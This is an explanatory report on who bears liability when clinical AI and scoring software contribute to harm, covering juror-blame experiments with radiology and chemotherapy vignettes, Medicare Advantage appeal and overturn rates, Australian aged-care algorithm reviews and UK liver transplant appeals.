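Medical Protection wants the UK government to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, broadly as the EU has done. It argues that doctors would use AI more readily if they knew who was liable, that developers would have a stronger reason to make their products safe, and that the NHS would recover some of the cost of faulty software.

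One of Medical Protection's two invented cases involves delayed care. A 64-year-old man has a chest X-ray after three months of coughing. The software highlights nothing, and a radiologist, reassured by this, reports no significant abnormality. Six months later the man has lung cancer that has spread, and a second look at the original X-ray finds an abnormality that should have led to more tests. Medical Protection thinks both the radiologist and the developer should be liable. The experiments support its view that the software could have contributed to the radiologist's mistake.

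Medical Protection also says that doctors risk a claim whether they follow the software or reject it. The grid suggests that this overstates the current risk, which lies mainly in following advice that colleagues would have rejected. A doctor can often avoid that by assessing the patient properly.

There is a serious case against moving liability away from clinicians. They are usually the only people in the chain who meet the patient, and they can notice what the data leave out. If they expected a developer to pay for their mistakes, some might check less carefully. Strict liability could also raise prices or keep small developers out of the market, and the NHS would then lose part of its savings on claims to more expensive contracts. The patient's claim might also take longer if the hospital and the developer argued over who caused the harm.

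The financial risk to individual doctors is also smaller than the phrase "liability sink" suggests. In England, state schemes cover negligence claims against hospital staff and family doctors for their NHS work, so few doctors would have to pay damages themselves. A finding of fault can still harm a doctor's career and health, as Lawton and colleagues stress. Doctors in private practice need their own cover. Medical Protection provides this cover, so it stands to save money if developers pay more of the claims.

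There is little evidence of a wave of unfair claims. Both of Medical Protection's cases are hypothetical, and it concedes that it may take several years to learn how many claims AI produces. The law firm JMW asks in its commentary, *AI in the NHS*, whether the fears are well founded. The taskforce believes existing law is adequate.

The objections are stronger against excusing clinicians than against making developers liable as well. A court can hold the radiologist responsible for missing an obvious abnormality and the developer responsible for software that failed to highlight it. To protect the patient from a long dispute, the hospital could pay first and recover the developer's share later, which is roughly what the non-delegable duty allows. Unlike this duty, strict liability would compensate the patient for a defect even if nobody had been careless.

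It would do much less for a patient whose care was delayed by a score that worked as designed. If the delay was caused by a lawful choice of target or a shortage of appointments, it did not result from a defect.

The government has not committed to a position. Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims* quotes the health department as promising to review the recommendations, and reports that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, is drafting guidance on AI liability. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing whether product liability should cover software and planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026. The medicines and devices regulator is also asking how manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians should share responsibility.

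## Experiments on whom jurors and doctors blame

Under the usual reading of malpractice law, a doctor who follows accepted practice is fairly safe from liability, whatever the software advised. But American juries decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, and jurors may care whether the doctor followed the software's advice. Too few negligence cases about medical AI have gone to trial to show whether they do, so researchers ask people to judge doctors in hypothetical cases.

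Each participant reads a vignette, a short written case, and then judges the doctor in it. The patient is always harmed, because without harm there would be no grounds to sue. The researchers write several versions that differ only in what the software advised or how the doctor responded, and assign them at random. If one group judges its doctor more harshly than another, the cause is either that difference or chance.

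### A chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) produced the first result, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, by surveying about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. They took their case from Price, Gerke and Cohen, who devised the liability grid. In it, a woman with ovarian cancer is treated at a hospital that routinely uses a program called Oncology-AI to advise on chemotherapy. The program recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the dose given harms the patient.

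Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. When the program advised the standard dose, the doctor who accepted the advice scored 5.77 and the doctor who rejected it scored 3.87. When it advised the non-standard dose, accepting scored 5.09 and rejecting scored 4.55. Participants did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting non-standard advice, although legal scholars had warned that doctors would put themselves at risk by accepting such advice from a computer.

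In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinion often decides the case. After excluding participants who didn't finish or failed attention checks, they analysed responses collected in 2023 and 2024 from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at four German academic hospitals.

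The experiment again used a two-by-two design, in which the advice was standard or non-standard and the doctor accepted or rejected it. Participants imagined that the patient had sued and that nobody disputed that the treatment had made her worse. Lay people acted as jurors, and doctors acted as medical experts. Both groups rated how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

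| Average rating out of 7 | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects standard advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts non-standard advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects non-standard advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper gives the German doctors' rating for accepting non-standard advice as 60.07, which must be a misprint because the scale stops at 7. The differences it reports between the groups are consistent with a rating of 6.07.

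### Why "follow both" fits

Tacconelli and colleagues compared the ratings with four models of how people might judge. Under "follow AI", people care only whether the doctor took the advice, so both doctors who accept it should be rated well. Under "follow standard care", people care only about the dose, so the doctor who accepts standard advice and the doctor who rejects non-standard advice should be rated equally well, because both give the usual 900 mg. Under the "discretionary" model, people defer to the doctor in every case, so all four ratings should be similar. Under "follow both", the advice and the dose each count, so accepting standard advice should be rated highest, rejecting it lowest, and the two non-standard cases in between.

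The American ratings follow that last pattern because participants gave only slightly more weight to agreement with the software than to normal practice. Among doctors who gave the standard dose, the one whose program had recommended it scored 0.42 points higher than the one whose program had not (5.45 against 5.03). The difference was also 0.42 among doctors who gave the non-standard dose (5.16 against 4.74). Giving the standard dose added 0.29 points, whether or not the doctor had followed the program. When the program recommends a non-standard dose, a doctor can follow the program or normal practice but not both, so accepting and rejecting the advice receive about the same rating.

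"Follow both" explains the German doctors' ratings less convincingly. They rated accepting the non-standard dose as highly as accepting the standard one, as "follow AI" predicts, and the statistical test that would separate the two models found no clear difference. With about 62 doctors per vignette, the test could easily have missed one. If German court experts think like these doctors, "the software recommended it" might be a better defence in front of them than in front of an American jury. But these doctors work at academic hospitals and may have little experience of giving evidence. They also rated the invented doctor's decisions about two-thirds of a point higher overall than the American public did.

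The later experiment found the same pattern among American adults, but the effect looks smaller. Rejecting standard advice lowered the doctor's rating by 1.90 points in the first experiment and 0.71 in the second. Even the lower of the two scores in the second experiment, 4.74, is above the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned towards calling even that doctor's decision reasonable. The ratings show which decision people find easier to defend, but not how often a doctor would lose in court.

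### When the software finds what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, a team based at Brown University, asked participants a question closer to the one jurors face: whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. In the cancer case, the mistake delayed treatment and the patient died, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

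| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learn its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learn its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row of a column. In the brain bleed case, a correct warning from the software raised the share siding with the patient by almost 17 percentage points. When the software also missed the abnormality, participants were not clearly less likely to side with the patient. A jury like these participants would therefore blame Medical Protection's hypothetical radiologist, who missed a lung cancer after the software highlighted nothing, about as often as it would without the software.

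When the software found the abnormality, some participants learned that its false discovery rate was 50%, meaning that half of the scans it flags are normal. When it missed the abnormality, some learned that its false omission rate was 1%, meaning that one in a hundred of the scans it clears is abnormal. Both figures helped the radiologist, although less in the cancer case. Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as magic and become more sympathetic once they know it makes mistakes. Participants may also have taken the 1% figure as a sign that the bleed was hard to see, since even a tool that rarely misses one had missed it.

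It isn't obvious that the 50% figure should have helped so much, since a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed is a strong reason to look at a scan again. With many scores, such as the first version of Epic's sepsis model, more than half of the alerts are false, so a doctor sued for dismissing one would have good reason to show the jury the false discovery rate. The hospital or vendor is more likely than the doctor to have that figure. Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the team, told AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that he expects this kind of evidence to matter in court.

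### One reading or two

In March 2026 the same team published an experiment in which the software always flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist always missed it. The only difference was whether the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, or twice, first without the software and again after seeing the flag. Of the 142 participants told about a single reading, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) told about two readings, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved.

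A second reading therefore removed most or all of the penalty for contradicting the software, even though the patient was no better off. We can't tell from the experiment whether participants valued the extra look or the radiologist's independent opinion, because the second radiologist provided both. The experiment also didn't cover cases where the software misses the abnormality too.

Hospitals usually decide how staff use such software, so a manager who saves a few minutes per scan by having the radiologist read it once instead of twice can expose the radiologist to more blame. Two readings take longer, and a department with a backlog has to take that time from other patients. Two readings are also impossible when a score orders a queue before anyone has looked at the patients, though a clinic could ask doctors to record their own view of a referral before they see its score.

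Baird describes the risk to radiologists in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects some to order follow-up scans they think unnecessary, which would make patients anxious and raise costs. Where scanners are scarce, these follow-ups would also delay other patients' scans.

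### The hospital's share of the blame

In all of these experiments, participants judged only the doctor. A participant who said the radiologist breached the duty of care may have thought the hospital behaved worse, but had no way to record that opinion. The results therefore can't confirm Elish's theory of the moral crumple zone. To test it, researchers have to let participants divide the blame.

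*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work so far. In surveys, the public mostly holds doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often name developers and institutions. A small vignette study by Berghea and colleagues, published this year, found that doctors accepted personal moral responsibility but thought the institution shared it. Choi and colleagues, also this year, found that the public blames hospitals more after an adverse event involving AI, unless clinicians visibly engage with the software's output.

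Choi's finding gives hospitals a reason to have a clinician review the software's output before it affects a patient. That may be good for patients if the clinician has time to think. If not, the clinician only appears to be checking, but the hospital gains the same protection and the clinician becomes the obvious person to blame. The clinician would then be a crumple zone of the kind Elish described, although nobody has shown that hospitals add clinicians for this purpose.

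Dina and colleagues plan to measure directly how people divide responsibility. About 300 Romanian adults will read four versions of a plan for facial surgery, from one in which software only analyses the images to one in which it writes the plan and the surgeon rarely changes it. After each version, they will rate how much responsibility they attribute to the surgeon, the hospital, the developer and unavoidable medical uncertainty. The researchers expect responsibility to move from the surgeon to the developer as the software does more, but they had collected no data when they published the design in September 2026.

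Even if the public does divide blame this way, American courts may be slow to do the same. Sheppard told AJMC that practitioners are left "holding the bag" because software companies usually have little exposure to liability in these cases.

### The doctor who doubts a deferral

Suppose a score recommends that a patient with a cough wait three months for a specialist, and guidelines would also allow the wait, but the doctor suspects something more serious. If the doctor accepts the score and the patient has cancer, the doctor has followed both normal practice and the software, which was the position rated best in the chemotherapy experiments. A doctor who overrides the score goes against both, and would be in the position rated worst if the patient came to harm. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid blame may therefore be safer accepting the delay, and automation bias also makes doctors more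 likely to accept it.

That comparison covers only cases where harm has already happened. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's risk of liability also depends on how likely harm is. Suppose a doctor would be found liable in 40% of cases where harm follows an accepted recommendation and 60% where it follows an override. If accepting the recommendation means waiting, with a 10% chance of serious harm, and overriding it means an urgent appointment, with a 2% chance, the doctor's risk of liability is 4% for accepting and 1.2% for overriding. At these invented liability rates, accepting is legally safer only if overriding would reduce the chance of harm by less than a third. A doctor with strong doubts should therefore override to protect themselves as well as the patient.

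Queues also differ from chemotherapy in who is harmed. The wrong dose harms the patient who gets it, but seeing a patient sooner than necessary mostly harms the people who wait longer as a result, and they are unlikely to find out why, let alone sue. Fear of a lawsuit is therefore a weaker reason to accept a deferral than to accept a dose. The experiments suggest more strongly that a doctor who signs a doubtful deferral without much thought has a good defence.

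The pressure to follow the score is greater when it flags a patient as urgent and the doctor thinks that patient can wait. This resembles the radiology experiments, because a doctor who is wrong has contradicted a correct warning. The safe course for the doctor is to leave every flagged patient at the front of the queue. In the invented clinic, 95 of the 135 flagged patients were not urgent. If a doctor reading the referrals correctly moved 60 of them back to the ordinary queue, the 50 urgent patients, including the ten whom the score missed, would wait about four days less on average. But a mistake about any of those 60 could end in court, and the doctor would get no credit from patients for the shorter waits.

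Other features of the vignettes may exaggerate the software's influence on jurors. Tobia's participants learned that Oncology-AI had all the relevant regulatory approvals, whereas many prioritisation scores never go before a regulator. They also heard no expert testimony. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* quotes Stremitzer's caution that liability depends on such testimony and on how jurors respond at trial. An expert who explained why a careful doctor might distrust the score could change many jurors' minds.

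Nobody in these experiments deliberated either, and deliberation could make the effect larger. If juries of twelve were drawn at random from the people who read about the brain bleed, at least seven jurors would start out on the patient's side in about 56% of juries with no AI involved, and in about 92% if the software had found the bleed. If juries tend to reach the verdict that most of their members favoured at the start, a 17-point difference between individuals would become a 36-point difference between verdicts. A persuasive juror could also change the others' minds.

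Most claims settle before reaching a jury. Lawyers negotiate based on what they think a jury would do, so a doctor's decision to contradict the software could still increase the settlement amount.

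## What appeal records show

When an insurer or agency uses a score to delay or refuse care, the patient can often ask it to review the decision. Appeals are much cheaper than lawsuits and far more common. Insurers record how many refusals patients appeal and how many of those they reverse. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are changed in the patient's favour. Because it leaves out decisions nobody appealed, it doesn't measure the share of all decisions that are wrong, though people often read it that way.

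### Refused admission, or told that a stay will end

Suppose a woman with a broken hip is ready to leave hospital for rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. The hospital or the facility asks her Medicare Advantage plan to approve the move. The plan has 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven days for any other (14 before 2026). If it refuses, it must send her a written notice that gives the reason and explains how to appeal.

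She or her doctor then has 65 days to appeal. The appeal goes first to the insurer, where a doctor who took no part in the refusal must decide it, within 72 hours if waiting could endanger her health. If that doctor also refuses, the insurer must send the case to an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare. After that she can appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals council and then a federal court, though few people can stay in hospital until a federal court rules.

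In the meantime she usually stays in hospital. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that many plans charge members for each day there, so the wait can cost her money. If she moves to the facility without approval, she may have to pay the whole bill.

A patient who is already in a facility appeals by a different route and has much less time. The plan must give at least two days' notice that coverage will end. Someone who learns on Monday that coverage ends on Wednesday has until noon on Tuesday to appeal. The appeal goes straight to an outside body, a Quality Improvement Organization, which normally decides within a day of receiving the records. The insurer has to prove that ending coverage is right. But if the patient loses, they must pay for every day they stayed after the date in the notice. A patient who wins can soon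 receive another notice, as Frank Perry did two days after he won.

The first notice of this kind need only give the date and explain how to appeal. The insurer has to give detailed reasons only after the patient appeals. Federal rules don't require either notice to mention a score, and an insurer that regards its forecast as a guide, as UnitedHealth does, would have no reason to list it as a reason for refusal. A patient could go through the whole process without learning that software had suggested the date.

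### 95% for nursing facilities, 36% for long-term hospitals

In June 2026 the US health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published two reports on requests for care after a hospital stay. Both use June 2024 data from 19 insurers that cover 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

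HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that the Medicare Advantage insurers it examined refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. One insurer refused 0.4% of requests and another 23%. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that for-profit plans refused 13% and non-profit plans 8%.

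naviHealth, UnitedHealth's subsidiary, handled half of all the requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. That looks worse than the average, but not by much. naviHealth must have issued nearly 60% of all the refusals, so if patients appealed its decisions as often as anyone else's, the overturn rate for the rest was about 92%. Its higher refusal rate is the more distinctive result.

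The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, has very different overturn rates. It covers two kinds of more intensive care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities treat people recovering from conditions such as strokes or brain injuries, and long-term care hospitals take patients with several serious conditions, often for more than 25 days. Insurers reversed 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. KFF lists the refusal rates alongside what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023.

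| | Average payment per stay | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% |

The more a stay costs, the more often insurers refuse it and the less often they reverse the refusal. Insurers would behave this way if they were protecting their money, but honest reviewers might too. A patient refused a $43,000 stay can often go to a cheaper facility that meets the same needs, while a patient refused a nursing facility may have nowhere to go but home. Three kinds of care are too few to tell which explanation is right.

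Overturn rates for rehabilitation also varied between insurers, from 14% to 86%. An insurer could have a rate of 14% because its first decisions are careful, or because its appeal reviews are no more careful than those decisions.

### Between 17% and 99%

Take 100 refusals for nursing facilities. Patients appeal 18 and win about 17, and nobody looks again at the other 82. Suppose for now that every appeal reaches the right answer. Then at least 17 refusals were wrong. If all 82 unappealed refusals were right, the total is 17, and if all of them were wrong, it is 99. With *a* for the share of refusals appealed and *r* for the overturn rate,

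lowest share of wrong refusals = a × r

highest share of wrong refusals = 1 − a × (1 − r)

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all prior authorization requests to Medicare Advantage plans. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of them (7.7%). Patients appealed 11.5% of the refusals and fully or partly won 80.7% of the appeals. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers individual policies sold through HealthCare.gov, and counts bills for care the patient has already had. Insurers refused about 85 million bills from providers in their networks. Patients appealed roughly 263,000 of these refusals, and insurers upheld 66% of the ones appealed.

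| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Marketplace bills | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Insurers overturned 95% of appealed refusals for nursing facilities and 36% of those for long-term hospitals. The minimum shares of all refusals that were wrong are closer, at 17% and 13%. Out of every 100 requests for a nursing facility, insurers refused 12 and later reversed about two of those refusals. Out of every 100 for a long-term hospital, they refused 65 and later reversed about eight, roughly four times as many despite the lower overturn rate.

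### What a reversal proves

The calculation assumed that appeals are decided correctly, and there are reasons to doubt that. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. In that case the patient was entitled to the care, but the insurer's reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on an incomplete file.

Insurers may also reverse refusals to protect their ratings. If an insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's public score for quality. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to reverse the refusals that are appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals for nursing facilities, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. This may mean that its first reviews were very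 poor, or that it was refusing care it was not prepared to defend before an independent reviewer. Neither would justify leaving patients without care because they didn't appeal.

The bigger unknown is how many unappealed refusals were wrong. Doctors and families presumably appeal their strongest cases, so unappealed refusals are probably wrong less often. If they were wrong half as often as the appealed ones, about 56% of all refusals for nursing facilities would be wrong, or about 25% if they were wrong a tenth as often.

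Reviewing a random sample of refusals, appealed or not, would show what share were wrong. OIG did this for an earlier report, published in 2022. It examined requests of all kinds that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. In KFF's figures for the same year, 7.5% of refusals were appealed and more than 80% of those were overturned, so at least 6% of all refusals were wrong. If both sets of figures are right, only about 8% of the unappealed refusals were wrong, a tenth of the rate among those appealed. The comparison is rough, since OIG's reviewers and the insurers' appeal staff may have used different standards for what counts as a wrong refusal. Still, it suggests that the share of wrong refusals across all Medicare Advantage requests is much nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

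Even so, 13% of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 would be more than half a million, and patients won only about 380,000 appeals that year. Nobody has published a similar sample for nursing facilities, where the share is at least 17%.

### The "90% error rate"

The patients suing UnitedHealth say that nH Predict, naviHealth's tool for forecasting the length of a stay, has an error rate of over 90%, because patients won over 90% of appeals. That figure is almost useless as a measure of error, because their complaint also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal. On those figures, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180. The share of wrong refusals could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%, depending on how many of the 99,800 refusals that were not appealed were wrong. The patients also use the low appeal rate to argue that UnitedHealth profits from refusals few people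 contest, which may well be true.

A refusal can also be wrong when the forecast was right. A tool might forecast a 20-day stay, and the patient might go home on day 20, but the insurer might have wrongly stopped paying on day 15. Measuring the tool's error would require comparing its forecasts with how long patients needed to stay, which appeal records don't show.

OIG's 97% for naviHealth may not confirm the patients' 90%. OIG counted requests for admission in June 2024, and naviHealth executive Allysia Druga swore that the company had stopped running nH Predict reports for such requests more than a year earlier. She also swore that it does not use the tool for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals. Becker's reports that naviHealth refused 68% and 73% of requests for those hospitals, respectively, higher shares than other reviewers refused. If Druga is right, naviHealth refuses a lot of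 care without using nH Predict, which weakens the case against the tool but does little to defend the company.

The lawsuit is mainly about people whose coverage ended during a stay, and OIG's two reports don't cover them. None of these data separate decisions made with an algorithm from decisions made without one. OIG recommended that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor involved. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and OIG lists it as open. If the data also recorded whether software had scored each request, CMS could compare decisions made with and without it. Until CMS collects that information, an insurer can deny that its software causes wrong refusals with little risk that anyone will prove otherwise.

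### Who appeals, and what the delay costs

People need to know they can appeal a refusal before they can do so. In a 2023 survey that KFF describes, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. More people with Medicare knew of this right (58%) than people with marketplace plans (34%). Only one in ten people who had had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal.

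Whether a refusal is appealed also depends on whether the patient has somebody to help. Appeal rates for refused requests ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. Members of different plans probably don't differ that much in determination, so more of the gap is probably explained by the work doctors and hospitals do on appeals and by how easy each plan makes it to appeal. A hospital has its own reason to appeal when a refusal leaves a patient in one of its beds, but few people have a similar reason to help a patient who has already gone home.

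Nursing home residents may be the worst placed to appeal, because many are likely to be too frail or confused to fill in a form. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40% of their requests for skilled care, against 11% for everybody else. Some of these refusals may be legitimate, because residents already have a bed and some nursing, and may not need the more intensive care that Medicare covers. OIG recommended that CMS look into this.

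The overturn rate counts a patient who wins an appeal as a success, even if the refusal delayed their care. The first refusal delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF. Most of a week in bed could matter to someone relearning to walk after a stroke, but these records show only how long people waited. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and campaigns against prior authorisation, argues in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that delays and refusals harm patients' well-being. That is very likely true of some patients, but nobody has followed up the people in these data to count how many were harmed.

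Software may make appealing easier. KFF says that new AI tools might predict whether an insurer will pay a claim, catch errors in paperwork and help patients and doctors write appeals, but it gives no evidence yet that appeals written with the tools succeed more often. If the tools work, they'll change what the overturn rate means. Suppose patients appealed 50 of the 100 refusals for nursing facilities instead of 18, and won 60% of the time. The refusals would be the same, and 30 patients would get their care instead of 17, but the overturn rate would fall from 95% to 60%. An insurer might wrongly claim that its decisions had improved. The share of refusals that were wrong could then be anywhere from 30% to 80%, a narrower range than before. Insurers could also use similar tools to answer appeals, which would be bad for patients if nobody on either side read the file.

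### Australian reviews of a binding score

An insurer's doctor who thinks a refusal was wrong can reverse it. But in Australian home care, the law stops assessors from replacing the algorithm's result, so it isn't obvious what a review can change.

The Medical Republic reported that by the time of the Senate hearing, people had made around 800 requests for review and the department had finalised 181. It had changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%. In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao gives later figures of 989 requests, 606 of which the department had finalised by early June.

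| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Changed or set aside | 132 |
| Confirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 22% of the cases it finalised, and in 59% of those where it either confirmed or changed the decision. The 59% figure is the fairer measure of how well decisions stood up to review, while 22% is closer to what a person asking for a review could expect. How to interpret these figures depends largely on why the 215 withdrawn cases were withdrawn. Some people might have got what they needed another way, while others might have given up or died.

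The monthly rate of review requests has risen about tenfold since 2024-25, when there were 170 in the whole year under the old system. Liao's figure of nearly sixfold compares about seven months of requests with twelve. Still, if assessments have continued at the 2024-25 pace of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than 1% of those assessed have requested a review. Hindustan Times notes that families often don't know the reasoning behind the result they want to challenge. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for accessible review as well as human oversight. The two are connected, because a person who can't see how the answers produced the result can't easily say which answer was wrong.

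Most of the 132 changes were probably corrections to assessors' answers, not decisions to overrule the algorithm. In Australian law, a reviewer normally has the same powers as the original decision-maker, who had no power to depart from the algorithm. A reviewer can correct an answer that an assessor recorded wrongly and run the algorithm again. The escalation route that the government added in July works similarly, since assessors can change what goes into the system but, in Liao's words, "the algorithm still has the final say on funding". If most of the changes were corrections, the reviews are some evidence of assessors' mistakes but very little evidence of the algorithm's, because a reviewer who has to apply a bad rule will confirm its result. The exceptional-circumstances route planned for January 2027 may be different, but the government hasn't yet shown how much freedom its reviewers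 will have.

Complaints can still expose a bad rule if somebody looks for patterns in them. On 3 June the government announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to capture how quickly they were getting worse. The change helps everyone with the diagnosis, including those who never complained. But it took seven months, and the Ombudsman found that the department had made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to SocialMag.

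### An appeal about joining the list, but not about rank

The UK has had a National Appeals Panel for liver transplants since January 2011. It hears appeals from transplant centres that want to add a patient who doesn't meet the national criteria to the waiting list. Each of the seven centres has one vote, but the centre making the appeal can't use its own, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. The panel normally decides within five working days, but when a patient could die within days, centres have 12 hours to respond.

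In its first ten years the panel heard 149 appeals and approved 128, or 86%. As with the insurers, this figure leaves out patients whose cases were never appealed. Only a centre can appeal, so a patient whose own doctors think the case is hopeless can't get a hearing. The panel heard about 15 appeals a year in a country that lists about 960 adults, which suggests that centres choose carefully.

Unlike the American and Australian figures, these records include patients' outcomes after the appeal. Of the 118 adults who won, 95 received a transplant, and 90% of those were alive five years later. The national figure is about 83% for adults having a planned first transplant. The groups differ in many ways, and those who won were young, with a median age of 39. But the result is good evidence that the panel was right to let them join the waiting list, which an overturn rate alone could not provide.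 It also raises the question of whether the criteria should have excluded them. If the panel keeps approving appeals for the same condition, as it has for some metabolic diseases, changing the criteria would spare later patients the appeal.

A successful appeal puts a patient on the waiting list but doesn't change their priority on it. Of the 23 adults who won but didn't get a transplant, ten became too ill and two died waiting. The panel has no power over the Transplant Benefit Score, so it could not have helped Sarah Meredith, who was already on the list. When the draft review proposed a way for patients to appeal against their priority, none existed. A patient can ask the centre to check that the blood results are correct, complain to NHS Blood and Transplant, or ask a court to review the policy, but none of these is an appeal against their rank.

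### Why a place in a queue is hard to appeal

A refusal comes with a date, a reason and a form, but a patient whom a score places low in a queue often gets no letter, because nobody thinks of the rank as a decision. The ten urgent patients whom the invented clinic's score missed would know only that they were waiting, like everyone else. They would have nothing to appeal against, because they wouldn't know that their referrals had been scored and left unflagged. The clinic's records would show no successful appeals, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign that the score was working.

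A liver patient's rank can also change from one offer to the next, because it depends on the donor and on who else is waiting. By the time a panel met to review a patient's rank for a particular liver, that liver would have gone to someone else. An insurer can reverse a refusal without taking care from anyone in particular, but a successful appeal about a rank moves another patient back. A fair panel would therefore have to consider patients who aren't present and don't know about the appeal.

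In Australian home care, people have a partial remedy because the priority category is a formal decision that they can ask to have reviewed. The stakes justify allowing reviews. *Support at Home leaving older people without care* (Egan, 2026) reports, citing the aged care inspector-general, that people with higher needs often wait nine to twelve months for services to start. *Never seen anything so complicated* (SBS News, 2026) describes a man who died after the system classed him as low priority. His death doesn't prove that the category was wrong or that faster help would have saved him, but a review that takes months is of little use to someone in his position, even if it succeeds.

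A clinic could write to every patient its score doesn't flag, which is simpler than a formal appeal. It would explain that software helped set the order, list the symptoms that would make a case urgent, and ask anyone who has them to get in touch. In the invented clinic that means 865 letters. Suppose half of the ten missed urgent patients reply, along with 5% of the 855 others. A doctor would then reread 48 referrals, which takes four hours at five minutes each, and would find five urgent patients. Reading 100 unflagged referrals at random would take twice as long and find about one. The reply rates are guesses, and the letters wouldn't help patients who feel well or can't read English, so the clinic would still need to check some of the referrals for patients who didn't reply.
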